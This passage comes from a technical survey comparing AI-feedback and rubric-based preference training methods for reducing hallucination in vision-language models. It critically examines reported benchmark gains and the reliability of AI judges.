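Most of the changes are small, but the POPE score fell by seven points, which is surprising for a test of whether a model recognizes the objects in a photograph. Lee also found that POPE scores fell, by 3.4 to 5.6 points depending on the type of question. To look for the cause, Lee adjusted the original LLaVA model's bias between "yes" and "no" until it answered "yes" as often as the trained model. Its accuracy was then within 0.8 points of the trained model's.

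Training therefore seems to have changed how readily the model says "yes" more than how well it recognizes objects. LLaVA 1.5 tends to say "yes" too often, and preferences that penalize false claims could make it say "yes" too rarely. This might also explain why accuracy rose on AMBER and fell on POPE, since saying "yes" less often helps when many of the statements are false and hurts when more of them are true.

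A single helpfulness score can also hide changes in specific abilities. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) reports almost the same overall score on LLaVA-Bench for LLaVA 1.5 7B (83.0) and RLAIF-V 7B (83.5). But RLAIF-V scored higher on detailed description (83.7 versus 74.4) and lower on conversation (75.8 versus 84.1). Yu and colleagues concluded from their own tests that RLAIF-V did not sacrifice other abilities. Later results support this for general visual ability (Lee also found no significant change on MMStar), but not for conversation or yes-or-no questions.

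### What remains to be gained in newer models

These independent tests all use a policy from 2023 that hallucinated in more than half of its descriptions. Newer models start from a lower rate. When the MiniCPM-V team applied the method to MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, for example, the rate fell by less than three points. Yu and colleagues write in the MiniCPM-V 4.5 report that the RLAIF-V stage improves accuracy without harming the quality or fluency of answers. The mixed results for the 7B model are a reason to test this claim on each new policy.

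Experiments with other preference data also suggest smaller gains. *VaPR*'s edited pairs improved LLaVA 1.5 models by an average of 6.5% over ten benchmarks, Qwen2-VL models by 4.0% and the newer Qwen2.5-VL models by 1.5%. The benchmarks mostly test reasoning and perception, so these averages do not show how much hallucination was left to remove.

*DA-DPO* (2026) measures hallucination more directly. Its developers trained Qwen2.5-VL 3B on 50,000 samples from a different preference dataset, using a variant of DPO that accounts for each pair's difficulty. The share of descriptions with a false object fell from 30.7% to 25.0%. On AMBER, the share of annotated objects that the model mentioned also fell, from 68.0% to 57.6%, and its POPE score dropped from 88.6 to 80.6. The developers conclude that the model kept its general abilities, which is true of some benchmarks but hard to reconcile with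 the drop on POPE. A newer policy can show the same side effects as RLAIF-V 7B with a much smaller reduction in hallucination, although the different data and algorithm prevent a direct comparison.

Wang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Oriented Preference Alignment for Enhancing Multi-Modal Comprehension Capability of MLLMs*, argue that the focus on hallucination is itself the limit, because a hallucination check cannot show which of two answers without false claims answers the question. They used Qwen2-VL-7B to write, revise and judge answers, but gave the judge a reference answer. An answer passed only if it implied the reference answer, included the important details, contradicted nothing in the reference and followed the instruction. The researchers paired passing answers with failing ones to make 89,000 preference pairs, and they report better general question answering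 and text reading as well as less hallucination. Here too the judge was no stronger than the policy, but it needed a correct answer supplied in advance.

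## FGAIF and FeedQuill: dividing the checks by error type and among several models

RLAIF-V's error count does not show which sentence was wrong or what kind of mistake it contained, and it does not reward detail. FGAIF and FeedQuill start from similar claim checks but use the results differently. FGAIF penalizes false objects, attributes and relations separately, at the point in the answer where each error occurs. FeedQuill has several VLMs check each claim and adds a second reward for detail.

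### Penalties for each sub-sentence

In *FGAIF*, Jing and Du (2024) collected descriptions of 3,500 photographs from the policy, a 7B version of LLaVA. They split each description into sub-sentences and used ChatGPT to extract three kinds of claim from each. Object claims state that something is in the picture, attribute claims give a property such as color or size, and relation claims connect two objects. LLaVA 1.5 then judged whether each claim was consistent with the image.

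For each kind of claim $k$, a sub-sentence gets one label. Let $f_i$ be 1 if the judge rejects claim $i$ and 0 if it accepts it:

$$f^{k}=\begin{cases}2 & \text{if the sub-sentence has no claims of kind } k\\[2pt] \operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_i f_i\right) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The function $\operatorname{sgn}$ gives 0 for a sum of zero and 1 for any positive sum, so one rejected claim is enough to mark the sub-sentence, and further rejections don't change the mark.

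Suppose the policy writes "A red motorcycle is parked next to a woman in a helmet" about the photograph of the riderless motorcycle, but the photograph shows no woman or helmet.

| Kind | Claims | Rejected | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | There is a motorcycle. There is a woman. There is a helmet. | 2 of 3 | 1 |
| Attribute | The motorcycle is red. | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| Relation | The motorcycle is next to a woman. The woman is in a helmet. | 2 of 2 | 1 |

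A sub-sentence such as "the scene is peaceful" makes no checkable claims and gets a 2 for all three kinds.

Three reward models, one for each kind of error, learn to predict these labels at the last token of each sub-sentence. They use the 13B version of LLaVA, so they are larger than the policy. PPO then trains the policy on 14,000 photographs with this reward for the token at position $t$:

$$r_t=-\sum_{k}\sum_{j}\mathbb{1}(t=T_j)\,w_k\,r_k^{j}$$

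Here $T_j$ is the position of the last token in sub-sentence $j$, $r_k^j$ is the reward model's output for errors of kind $k$, and $w_k$ is that kind's weight. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at the end of a sub-sentence and 0 elsewhere. The policy therefore receives a penalty right after the faulty sub-sentence, whereas a reward model that scores whole answers gives a single score at the end of the answer.

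### What the separate rewards added

The table compares FGAIF with LLaVA-RLHF, which Sun and colleagues trained on human preferences, and with versions of FGAIF with some parts removed. Jing and Du counted false objects in descriptions of 1,000 photographs.

| 7B model | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | Descriptions with a false object | POPE, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 76% | 22.0% | 66.4 |
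| LLaVA-RLHF | 68% | 7.0% | 81.5 |
| FGAIF without reinforcement learning | 67% | 7.0% | 81.0 |
| One reward model for whole answers | 60% | 7.0% | 81.4 |
| FGAIF without the object reward | 56% | 6.8% | 81.5 |
| FGAIF without the attribute reward | 45% | 6.3% | 82.4 |
| FGAIF without the relation reward | 44% | 6.4% | 82.6 |
| FGAIF | 36% | 6.2% | 83.4 |

The version without reinforcement learning, which used no AI feedback, already has nearly all of the improvement over LLaVA on the last two measures. This is probably because Jing and Du used the same base model as LLaVA-RLHF, which had received additional supervised training. FGAIF's descriptions are also less than a third as long as LLaVA's, which leaves fewer opportunities to name an object that isn't there.

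On MMHal-Bench, the feedback removed hallucinations from about 30 of the 96 answers. Each reward contributed, and the one for objects mattered most. A single reward model for whole answers, also trained on AI labels, achieved less than a quarter of this gain. That model combines the error types and scores each answer only once, at the end. Jing and Du did not test a combined reward for each sub-sentence, so the experiment does not show whether it helps more to separate the types of error or to locate them.

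Some earlier models beat FGAIF on individual measures, although the paper claims it outperforms them on all. LLaVA-RLHF 7B was more accurate on POPE's hardest questions (80.7% against 79.6%), which ask about absent objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. MiniGPT-4, another open VLM, hallucinated less often than FGAIF on MMHal-Bench, in 24% of its answers.

FGAIF can weight one kind of error more heavily than another, but it gives a dangerous false object the same weight as a trivial one. HSA-DPO, the method in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (2024), takes severity into account. It trains a detector on AI-generated labels for hallucinations in individual sentences. The detector finds errors in further answers, and a rewriting step corrects them to produce preference pairs. A modified form of DPO then gives priority to the most serious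 hallucinations. Unlike RLAIF-V, HSA-DPO does not need two sampled answers that differ in quality, because the rewriting step supplies the better one.

### FeedQuill's rewards for accuracy and detail

FeedQuill, which Ye, Zeng and colleagues introduced in *Painting with Words* (2025), also begins with answers sampled from a VLM. A language model splits them into "primitive information units", the smallest statements that make sense on their own. These are much like RLAIF-V's claims, but can include inferences about the scene as well as direct descriptions.

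Several open VLMs then answer "yes" or "no" to whether each claim is correct. The paper cites the reports on InternVL 1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 for these models but does not name the exact versions. Ye and colleagues ensemble the models' results but do not give the rule for combining them. The rule matters because requiring every model to accept a claim would let fewer false claims pass but also reject more true ones. They also do not compare the ensemble with a single verifier, so FeedQuill's results are not evidence that several verifiers work better than one.

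Each answer gets two scores. If it contains $N$ claims, of which $N_{\text{true}}$ pass the check, they are

$$c_p=\frac{N_{\text{true}}}{N},\qquad c_r=N$$

The researchers build one set of preference pairs from each score and train a reward model on each set. PPO then maximizes a weighted sum of the two reward models' outputs, $R_p$ for accuracy and $R_r$ for detail:

$$r=R_p+0.5\,R_r$$

An appendix describes the second score, for detail, as the number of valid statements, but the method section defines it as the number of all statements. Under the method section's definition, false claims also raise the detail score, and only the accuracy reward discourages them.

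The accuracy score is a percentage, a measure that Yu and colleagues had rejected in favor of counting errors. Ye and colleagues object that counting errors may lead a model to give empty responses or add true but irrelevant statements. The detail reward discourages empty responses but not irrelevant additions, which can raise both of FeedQuill's scores.

### A safe caption and a rich one

Suppose the policy writes three captions for the motorcycle photograph. The first, safe caption is "A motorcycle is parked at the side of a road." The second, rich caption adds the color, the helmet on the seat, the brick wall and other details, but gives the wrong number of cars. The third invents most of its details. The reward values in this example are hypothetical.

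| | Safe caption | Rich caption | Mostly invented caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 3 | 12 | 20 |
| Correct claims | 3 | 11 | 4 |
| Share correct | 100% | 92% | 20% |
| Accuracy reward | 1.0 | 0.6 | −1.5 |
| Detail reward | −1.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Combined reward | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.7 |

The safe caption scores highest under the accuracy reward alone. It would also win under RLAIF-V's count, because it has no errors and the rich caption has one. When the detail reward is added, the rich caption wins, because half of its 2.0-point lead in detail over the safe caption outweighs its 0.4-point deficit in accuracy. The mostly invented caption has the highest detail reward but still comes last.

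Counting claims is a crude measure of completeness, since it does not show whether a caption covers what matters in the picture. For testing, Ye and colleagues use human descriptions instead. Their benchmark, DeCapBench, has 400 images with very detailed captions that human experts split into claims. Its metric, DCScore, calculates precision $s_p$ and recall $s_r$:

$$s_p=\frac{|P_{\text{true}}|}{|P|},\qquad s_r=\frac{|Q|+|P_{\text{true}}\setminus Q|}{|O|+|P_{\text{true}}\setminus Q|}$$

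$P$ is the set of claims in the model's caption, and $P_{\text{true}}$ is the subset that are correct. $O$ is the set of claims in the human caption, and $Q$ is the set of the model's claims that the human caption supports. Correct details that the human left out, $P_{\text{true}}\setminus Q$, count in both the numerator and the denominator of recall, so a model gets credit for including them.

If the human caption contains 20 claims, including all three from the safe caption, the safe caption's recall is 3/20, or 15%. If the human caption also supports 10 of the rich caption's 11 correct claims, the rich caption's recall is 11/21, or 52%. Combining precision and recall gives an F1 of 0.26 for the safe caption and 0.67 for the rich one. The full metric averages this F1 with a second F1 that counts only claims directly describing the image.

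On 500 captions, DCScore had a correlation of 0.66 with human ratings, compared with 0.35 for a score based on RLAIF-V's method. Completeness is one of DCScore's advantages, but it can also draw on a human caption and use GPT-4o as the verifier.

### Which parts of FeedQuill mattered

Ye and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 with each reward separately and with both together.

| Reward | LLaVA-in-the-Wild, 7B | DeCapBench, 7B | LLaVA-in-the-Wild, 13B | DeCapBench, 13B |
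|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 65.3 | 24.5 | 72.8 | 25.6 |
| Accuracy only | 67.3 | 25.2 | 74.3 | 26.2 |
| Detail only | 46.2 | 10.0 | 56.9 | 15.1 |
| Both | 76.0 | 34.5 | 78.3 | 37.7 |

Used alone, the accuracy reward helped little and the detail reward made results much worse, but combining them improved both measures much more than the accuracy reward did alone. The comparison does not include a hallucination benchmark, so it does not show whether adding the detail reward to the accuracy reward causes more errors, or how many.

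In another experiment, the researchers varied which models wrote the answers in the preference data, with LLaVA 1.5 13B as the policy. The mmHal-V benchmark covers the same types of question as MMHal-Bench, and higher scores are better.

| Source of the answers | mmHal-V | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | DeCapBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 2.33 | 72.8 | 25.6 |
| The policy itself | 2.74 | 75.1 | 26.3 |
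| Other LLaVA models | 2.53 | 71.5 | 34.8 |
| Both | 2.83 | 78.3 | 37.7 |

The paper's version of this table uses the 7B model's scores as the baseline, which makes the gains look larger. It reports a gain of 13.0 points on LLaVA-in-the-Wild, but the gain over the untrained 13B model is 5.5 points.

Using the policy's own answers reduced hallucination more, which is consistent with RLAIF-V's approach, while using other models' answers improved detailed captions more. FeedQuill may be better able than DPO to use other models' answers because it trains reward models on them, and these then score new answers from the policy. In DPO, the policy learns from the answers directly.

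Reward models trained on FeedQuill's preference data also generalized better than those trained on several earlier datasets. Ye and colleagues trained a reward model on each dataset and tested it on held-out pairs from six of them. The FeedQuill reward model picked the preferred answer 75.2% of the time on average, compared with 64.5% for the one trained on RLAIF-V data. It was slightly ahead even on RLAIF-V's own pairs (69.4% against 68.1%). A reward model trained on POVID's rule-made pairs was right on 99.5% of POVID's held-out pairs but only 30.6% of the human corrections from *RLHF-V*. The second figure is far below chance, which suggests that the model had learned a superficial difference that favored the wrong answer in *RLHF-V*.

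### Gains with different base models

FeedQuill improved detailed captions for all five policies that Ye and colleagues trained.

| Policy | mmHal-V | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | DeCapBench | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 1.85 → 2.60 | 65.3 → 76.0 | 24.5 → 34.5 | 33.1 → 35.8 |
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | 2.33 → 2.83 | 72.8 → 78.3 | 25.6 → 37.7 | 34.3 → 38.3 |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 2.58 → 2.93 | 79.8 → 82.4 | 35.7 → 52.7 | 37.6 → 38.6 |
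| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 2.95 → 3.76 | 85.2 → 87.1 | 36.3 → 53.3 | 40.4 → 41.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 2.94 → 3.10 | 90.7 → 100.5 | 43.5 → 55.7 | 61.7 → 62.4 |

General ability, measured by MMStar, did not decline even though PPO used only captioning tasks. The strongest policy improved less on hallucination than the others, but its captions still gained 12 points.

DeCapBench measures almost exactly what the model was rewarded for during training, so it is the benchmark most likely to exaggerate the benefit. It is also the one where the trained LLaVA-OneVision beat GPT-4o, 55.7 to 53.4. In WildVision's open-ended conversations, GPT-4o was far ahead, 89.4 to 59.6.

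With LLaVA 1.5 7B as the policy, RLAIF-V and FeedQuill scored almost the same on mmHal-V (2.59 and 2.60) and identically on LLaVA-in-the-Wild (76.0). FeedQuill scored higher on DeCapBench (34.5 against 28.2) and named a false object in fewer descriptions (5.1% against 8.5%). The two methods also differ in their verifiers, training algorithm and amount of data, so the detail reward may not be the only cause of FeedQuill's better results.

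### A similar reward on a newer model

Jain, Barkur and colleagues (2026), in *A Glance Is All You Need*, used a FeedQuill reward as a baseline for training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write detailed captions. In their version, a judge calculates an F1 score from the caption's claims, and the reward adds this score to measures of the caption's similarity to the image and to machine-written captions. The original FeedQuill instead uses separate reward models for accuracy and detail.

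The researchers tested the models on 400 images from ImageInWords, which also supplied the images for DeCapBench. They measured precision by having GPT-4o check the claims in the captions, and recall by having it answer multiple-choice questions about each image from the caption alone.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Average words | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no extra training | 0.788 | 0.600 | 0.6815 | 348 | 8.7 |
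| FeedQuill-style reward | 0.797 | 0.597 | 0.6823 | 164 | 9.0 |
| CapMAS | 0.847 | 0.600 | 0.7025 | 190 | 115.3 |
| SimLoss | 0.849 | 0.599 | 0.7023 | 115 | 5.8 |

The FeedQuill-style reward halved the length of the captions without losing much information, but it barely changed F1. Jain and colleagues attribute this to a noisy and indirect reward. Because they changed FeedQuill's reward, the result is only weak evidence against the original method, but it shows that a claim-based reward does not always improve a newer model.

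CapMAS shows that claim checks can still be useful for captions. It writes five captions, merges them, checks every claim with a VLM and removes the rejected ones. This raised precision by six points but took 13 times as long as writing a single caption. SimLoss, the paper's own method, achieved the same precision without a judge. It trains the VLM so that its internal representation of an image matches a fixed image encoder's representation of the same image and differs from the representations of other images.

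### Do more judges help?

Combining several judges' verdicts should help when the judges make different mistakes. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?*, tested the effect of including poor judges. Five models answered questions from a benchmark with 2,400 question-answer pairs about 217 videos, and other models rated the answers from 1 to 5. The questions covered 11 subjects, such as the order of events and actions that never happen in the video.

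The researchers compared the ratings with those from a debate between text-only models that had the correct answers. They measured agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which gives partial credit for close ratings. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4o was the most reliable judge of the videos. GPT-4o mini and InternVL2 averaged around 0.1, and Video-LLaVA and LLaMA-VID were close to zero. Video-LLaVA gave almost every answer a 4. In a second test, on another dataset, it gave a 4 to 3,917 of 4,000 answers.

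Liu and Zhang pooled the judgments by giving GPT-4o the other judges' reviews and asking it for a final rating. They also tried a version that included only the most reliable judges for each subject. The table gives average kappa values, with a separate column for the six subjects where the two versions' results differ.

| Judge | All 11 subjects | Six subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.41 | 0.47 |
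| GPT-4o with all reviews | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o with selected reviews | 0.30 | 0.42 |

Pooling the reviews gave less reliable judgments than GPT-4o alone. Selection recovered much of the loss on the six subjects but still did no better than GPT-4o alone. On the other five subjects, the percentage averages with all reviews and with selected reviews are the same to two decimal places, so selection may not have changed the group of judges.

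The experiment shows that a good judge can give worse ratings after reading bad reviews. It does not test a vote, in which each judge's verdict counts separately. The debate also included GPT-4o as a text-only participant, which may have favored GPT-4o as a judge, and the study has no human ratings to check this. Video-LLaVA, the weakest judge, still rated most answers too highly after fine-tuning to improve its understanding of videos, and it agreed only slightly better with the debate.

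Voting keeps judges from influencing one another, but it fails when they share a bias. Jain and colleagues cite *Beyond Consensus* (2025) as evidence that language-model judges accept about 96% of valid outputs but detect fewer than 25% of invalid ones, and that majority voting does not remove this bias. If each judge misses most false claims, a majority will usually miss them too. In FeedQuill, this would raise the accuracy scores of captions that contain plausible but false details.

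Accurate judges can also share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten language-model judges provided only as much information as about 3.5 independent ones. The most accurate judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.21 for all ten. These judges made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, even when they came from different companies. Combining frontier judges with open-weight ones gave the most accurate majority vote. So a somewhat weaker judge can be worth including if it makes different mistakes, though Video-LLaVA's nearly constant ratings added almost no information.

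Pooling is more promising when judges differ mainly in strictness, because a majority vote keeps the strictest or most lenient model from deciding the result alone. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 41.7% of the assertions it checked, GPT-5.4 Thinking 53.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 63.5%. These figures compare the models only with one another, so they do not show which level of strictness is right. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* recommends using a small set of trusted labels to choose between majority voting and methods that filter the judges' verdicts.

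## Rubrics: judging an answer criterion by criterion

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, based on the question. The judge applies the same list to every answer to that question, so an answer can lose points for leaving something out. Methods that split an answer into claims can check only what the answer contains.

Rubrics suit questions where visible facts are only part of the answer. In the earlier example of the shop sign and the clock, the answer gave both times correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. A rubric can include the criterion "States that the shop is still open", which that answer fails. For a chart, it can require the right comparison as well as the right numbers. For an open-ended question, it can cover completeness or clarity, which are not properties of any single claim. VLFeedback also used criteria, but the same three for every question.

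Unlike claim checks, rubrics can miss invented details if no criterion covers them. An answer that mentions a dog that isn't in the picture can still get full marks if it meets every criterion.

### Separate preference models for text

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) tested criterion-by-criterion judging with text-only models. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of answers on one principle at a time, using about a dozen principles such as factuality, toxicity and conciseness. Williams trained a separate preference model for each principle and combined their scores into a reward for PPO.

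Crowdworkers clearly preferred a Llama 2 7B model trained this way to one trained with a single preference model. Preference models based on GPT-2 medium, which is about a twentieth of the size, produced a policy as good as the one trained with a single Llama-based preference model. Seven ways of combining the scores gave similar results, so the benefit seems to come from separating the principles. But the advantage was smaller for larger policies, and it may be small for current models.

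Separate scores can also expose faults in the data. When Williams fitted the weights to human preferences, only the weight for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, had an unexpected sign, because people had tended to prefer the more sycophantic answers. A developer can change that weight without collecting new labels.

### How rDPO writes and applies a rubric

*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) introduced rDPO, which uses a new rubric for each image and question. The paper is from a team at Huawei, not the RLAIF-V group. Four open VLMs first answer a large pool of questions, and the researchers keep the questions on which the models disagree. Several unnamed "frontier reasoning models" then draft rubrics independently. A further prompt merges the drafts and keeps the criteria that most of them share. The final collection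 has 300,000 questions with rubrics.

Each criterion comes with a reference answer and a weight from 1 to 3. Essential criteria cover what the user asked for, and additional ones cover intermediate steps or useful background. The model that writes the rubric receives a dataset's human answers only if they are trustworthy, and it must then check that they meet every essential criterion.

The judge receives the image, the question, the rubric and one answer. It gives each criterion a credit of 0, 0.5 or 1. The judge does this three times, and a program takes the median credit $s_k$ for each criterion. With weights $w_k$, the answer's score is

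$$r=\sum_k w_k s_k$$

In one of the paper's examples, the question is how likely it is that a randomly picked marble is not red. The image is a table with 11 marbles, four green and the rest red. Answer A is 8/11, which comes from misreading the table, and answer B is 4/11.

| Criterion | Type | Weight | Credit for A | Credit for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probability is 4/11 | Essential | 3 | 0 | 1 |
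| There are 11 marbles in total | Additional | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four marbles are not red | Additional | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total score | | | 1 | 5 |

The researchers build preference pairs from 32 answers that the policy writes to each question. The preferred answer must get full credit on the essential criteria, with at most one partial credit. The rejected answer must fail an essential criterion or get partial credit on at least two. The two scores must also differ by a minimum margin. The researchers keep the four qualifying pairs with the largest score differences and use no answer more than twice.

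The paper's experiments on pair selection used a minimum margin of 5. If that margin applies to scores calculated as above, the marble answers would not form a pair, because they differ by only 4. A rubric with a total weight of 5 could produce a pair only from a perfect answer and one with no credit. The training data would then favor questions with long rubrics, even where a short rubric separates right from wrong answers well.

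### Judge accuracy with and without rubrics

Yu, Hong and colleagues tested two open judges on five benchmarks. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token, while Qwen3-VL-32B uses all of its parameters. The table gives the percentage of pairs each judge ordered correctly. The VisionArena and WildVision pairs come from users' votes.

| Judge and prompt | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench | MLLM-as-a-Judge | VisionArena | WildVision | Average |
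|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30B, ordinary prompt | 75.8 | 65.5 | 70.7 | 74.1 | 72.5 | 71.7 |
| 30B, step-by-step reasoning | 72.5 | 60.2 | 70.2 | 72.2 | 70.8 | 69.2 |
| 30B, rubric | 82.1 | 73.5 | 69.1 | 75.5 | 73.9 | 74.8 |
| 32B, ordinary prompt | 79.4 | 70.7 | 72.2 | 75.4 | 71.8 | 73.9 |
| 32B, step-by-step reasoning | 81.2 | 72.2 | 71.8 | 74.6 | 72.5 | 74.5 |
| 32B, rubric | 83.0 | 72.5 | 68.9 | 76.8 | 74.0 | 75.1 |
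| GPT-5.4, no rubric | 81.9 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 69.8 | 74.9 |

With rubrics, the 30B judge's average nearly matched GPT-5.4's. Asking the judges to reason step by step made the 30B judge worse on all five benchmarks and the 32B judge slightly better on three.

With rubrics, the 30B judge gained six to eight points on Multimodal RewardBench and VL-RewardBench, which contain many questions with checkable answers. It gained only 1.4 points on each set of user votes, and both it and GPT-5.4 did worse with rubrics on MLLM-as-a-Judge. Although the two judges' averages were close, GPT-5.4 remained almost five points ahead on VL-RewardBench.

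A rubric also doesn't guarantee consistent scoring. In an example about whether a door was open, one additional criterion concerned a door on the left. Neither answer mentioned that door, but the judge gave no credit to one answer and half credit to the other for this criterion.

### Results after DPO

The researchers used Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B as the policy and compared two ways to choose pairs from its answers. Outcome-based filtering uses only the correctness of the final answer, while rubric-based filtering uses the rules described above.

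| Test | Before DPO | Outcome-based pairs | Rubric-based pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D, science diagrams | 84.1 | 78.5 | 86.0 |
| ChartQA, charts | 82.3 | 75.5 | 83.0 |
| M3CoT, multi-step reasoning | 77.0 | 73.5 | 79.1 |
| Average | 81.1 | 75.8 | 82.7 |

The rubrics improved the policy on all three tests, but by only 1.6 points on average. Most of the gap between the methods arises because training on outcome-based pairs lowered the scores. This is surprising, because these tests also grade the final answer. The drop may occur because a correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning, which DPO then reinforces. The rubric method also selects pairs by margin, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the criteria.

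A larger experiment used the team's own benchmark. The policy's average rose from 59.5 to 61.0, with most of the improvement in perception and almost none in reasoning. The paper emphasizes a gain of 8.7 points, but that gain is measured against the same model with an instruction to be concise, an instruction that lowered its score to 52.4. Without the rules about essential criteria, the trained model scored 58.4, slightly worse than before training. None of these experiments used a standard hallucination benchmark, so they don't show whether the policy invents details that the rubrics leave out.

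### VL-MDR: choosing from 21 dimensions

*Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang et al., 2026) introduced VL-MDR, a reward model that selects criteria from a fixed list of 21 dimensions instead of writing new ones. The dimensions fall into seven groups, ranging from fine-grained perception, which includes object counting and location, to mathematics and safety. Most are skills needed to answer the question. None is hallucination itself, although the abstract gives it as an example of a dimension.

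For each question, VL-MDR predicts which three dimensions matter most and how much weight each should have. It then scores the answer on all three and combines the scores:

$$R=\sum_{k\in K}\alpha_k\,\sigma(s_k)$$

Here $K$ is the set of three selected dimensions, $s_k$ is the answer's raw score on dimension $k$, and the weights $\alpha_k$ add up to 1. The function $\sigma$ is the same as in the DPO loss. The selected dimensions and their weights depend only on the image and question, so they are the same for every answer. VL-MDR does not write out its reasoning, which makes it about twice as fast as judges that do.

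With 200,000 training pairs, a reward model that gave one overall score reached 64.6% on VL-RewardBench. Splitting the score into 21 dimensions raised this to 68.7%, and also training the model on verdicts for each dimension raised it to 70.8%. The verdicts therefore account for about a third of the total gain.

VL-MDR's advantage almost disappears after DPO. Chen and colleagues used several reward models to choose the best and worst of six answers from LLaVA-OneVision-7B, then trained that model on each set of pairs. Its WildVision score rose from 54.9 to 68.3 with VL-MDR's pairs and to 68.2 with those from Skywork-VL Reward, which gives only one overall score. The two trained models had identical MMHal-Bench scores. VL-MDR's dimensions may help a developer understand a score, but these results do not show that they produce a better policy.

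### What a consensus filter removes

VL-MDR's training data began as 414,200 preference pairs from seven datasets, including VLFeedback and RLAIF-V. Three large open VLMs (Qwen3-VL-235B, GLM-4.5V and InternVL3-78B) chose the relevant dimensions and compared the answers on each, then each gave an overall verdict. Chen and colleagues kept a pair only if all three overall verdicts matched the original label. About 321,300 pairs, or 77.6%, passed.

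The filter removes many wrong labels because it rejects a pair if even one judge detects the mistake. It also removes pairs whose answers are close in quality and correctly labeled pairs that one judge got wrong. The remaining pairs are easier on average, so the reward model trains on fewer difficult ones.

It cannot detect a mistake that all three judges share with the original annotator. This matters most for pairs whose original labels came from AI models. If GPT-4V preferred a long answer with invented details and the three newer judges do too, the pair passes.

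The high pass rate does not show how often this happens. If the judges' errors were independent and every original label were right, each judge would need to be about 92% accurate for 77.6% of pairs to pass. In the same paper, InternVL3-78B scores 58.0% on VL-RewardBench. The training pairs may be easier, since that benchmark is deliberately difficult, but shared errors would also raise the pass rate.

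The filter also leaves the verdicts on individual dimensions largely unchecked, since the original datasets have no such labels. In 64.3% of the pairs before filtering, all three dimension verdicts matched the overall verdict. Chen and colleagues treat this as evidence of reliability, but the judge was prompted to base its overall verdict mainly on the dimensions, and a judge that simply gave every verdict in a pair to the same answer would always produce a match.

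### Whether judges can keep criteria apart

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges can prefer one answer on one criterion and the other answer on another. Human annotators compared pairs of answers on up to five criteria, including completeness, hallucination and expressiveness for open-ended prompts, and logic and efficiency for reasoning prompts. The benchmark has 425 prompts and 1,425 human labels for single criteria. The researchers discarded pairs on which three strong judges agreed about overall quality, the kind that VL-MDR's filter keeps, so the scores describe performance on hard pairs.

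Of the 25 models tested, OpenAI's o4-mini was the most accurate, averaging 69.7% on open-ended criteria and 80.9% on reasoning criteria. It got every criterion right for only 32.8% of open-ended prompts and 53.2% of reasoning prompts. These figures are low largely because each prompt has about 3.3 criteria. If errors were independent, the expected figures would be roughly 30% and 49%.

Accuracy also varied between criteria. On open-ended prompts, GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of hallucination, at 75.7%, but reached only 58.6% on expressiveness, where GPT-4o scored 76.2%. Different criteria may therefore need different judges.

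Training on overall verdicts did not solve the problem. The table compares Qwen2.5-VL-7B with three judges trained from it. The last two columns cover only prompts where people preferred different answers on different criteria. They show how often the judge also split its verdicts on at least one pair of those criteria.

| Judge | Accuracy, open-ended | Accuracy, reasoning | Split verdicts, open-ended | Split verdicts, reasoning |
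|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.4% | 55.3% | 36.1% | 66.1% |
| R1-Reward | 55.8% | 54.5% | 45.6% | 62.4% |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 55.7% | 53.2% | 39.3% | 49.5% |
| UnifiedReward | 55.2% | 59.5% | 16.5% | 22.0% |

A judge that chose at random on each criterion would prefer different answers on different criteria at least half the time. UnifiedReward did this much less often, which suggests that it usually chose one answer overall and preferred it on every criterion. Still, all three trained judges became more accurate on visual grounding, which is whether an answer refers to relevant details in the image.

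These results are a reason to doubt the separate verdicts on each dimension behind VL-MDR. InternVL3-78B, one of the three models that supplied those verdicts, averaged about 65% on both parts of *Multi-Crit*. The results are less relevant to rDPO, because *Multi-Crit* uses general criteria such as "clarity", while an rDPO rubric gives the judge the expected answer.

### Who writes the rubric

In the marble example, the model that writes "4/11" in the rubric has already solved the problem. The judge only has to check whether the answer contains that fraction, so part of the 30B judge's improvement probably comes from the stronger models' ability to interpret the image, or from human answers those models received. Yu, Hong and colleagues do not report a test with rubrics written by the 30B judge, which would show how much the criteria help without this outside knowledge.

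Like VLFeedback, rDPO passes on abilities from stronger models, but it uses those models only to write one rubric per question, which a cheaper judge can then use to score every answer from any policy. A mistake in the rubric therefore affects every answer to that question. If the reference lists four planes when the image shows three, a careful judge will reject the correct answers, and scoring each answer several times won't help. Merging rubric drafts from several models can remove a mistake made by one of them, but not one that most of them make.

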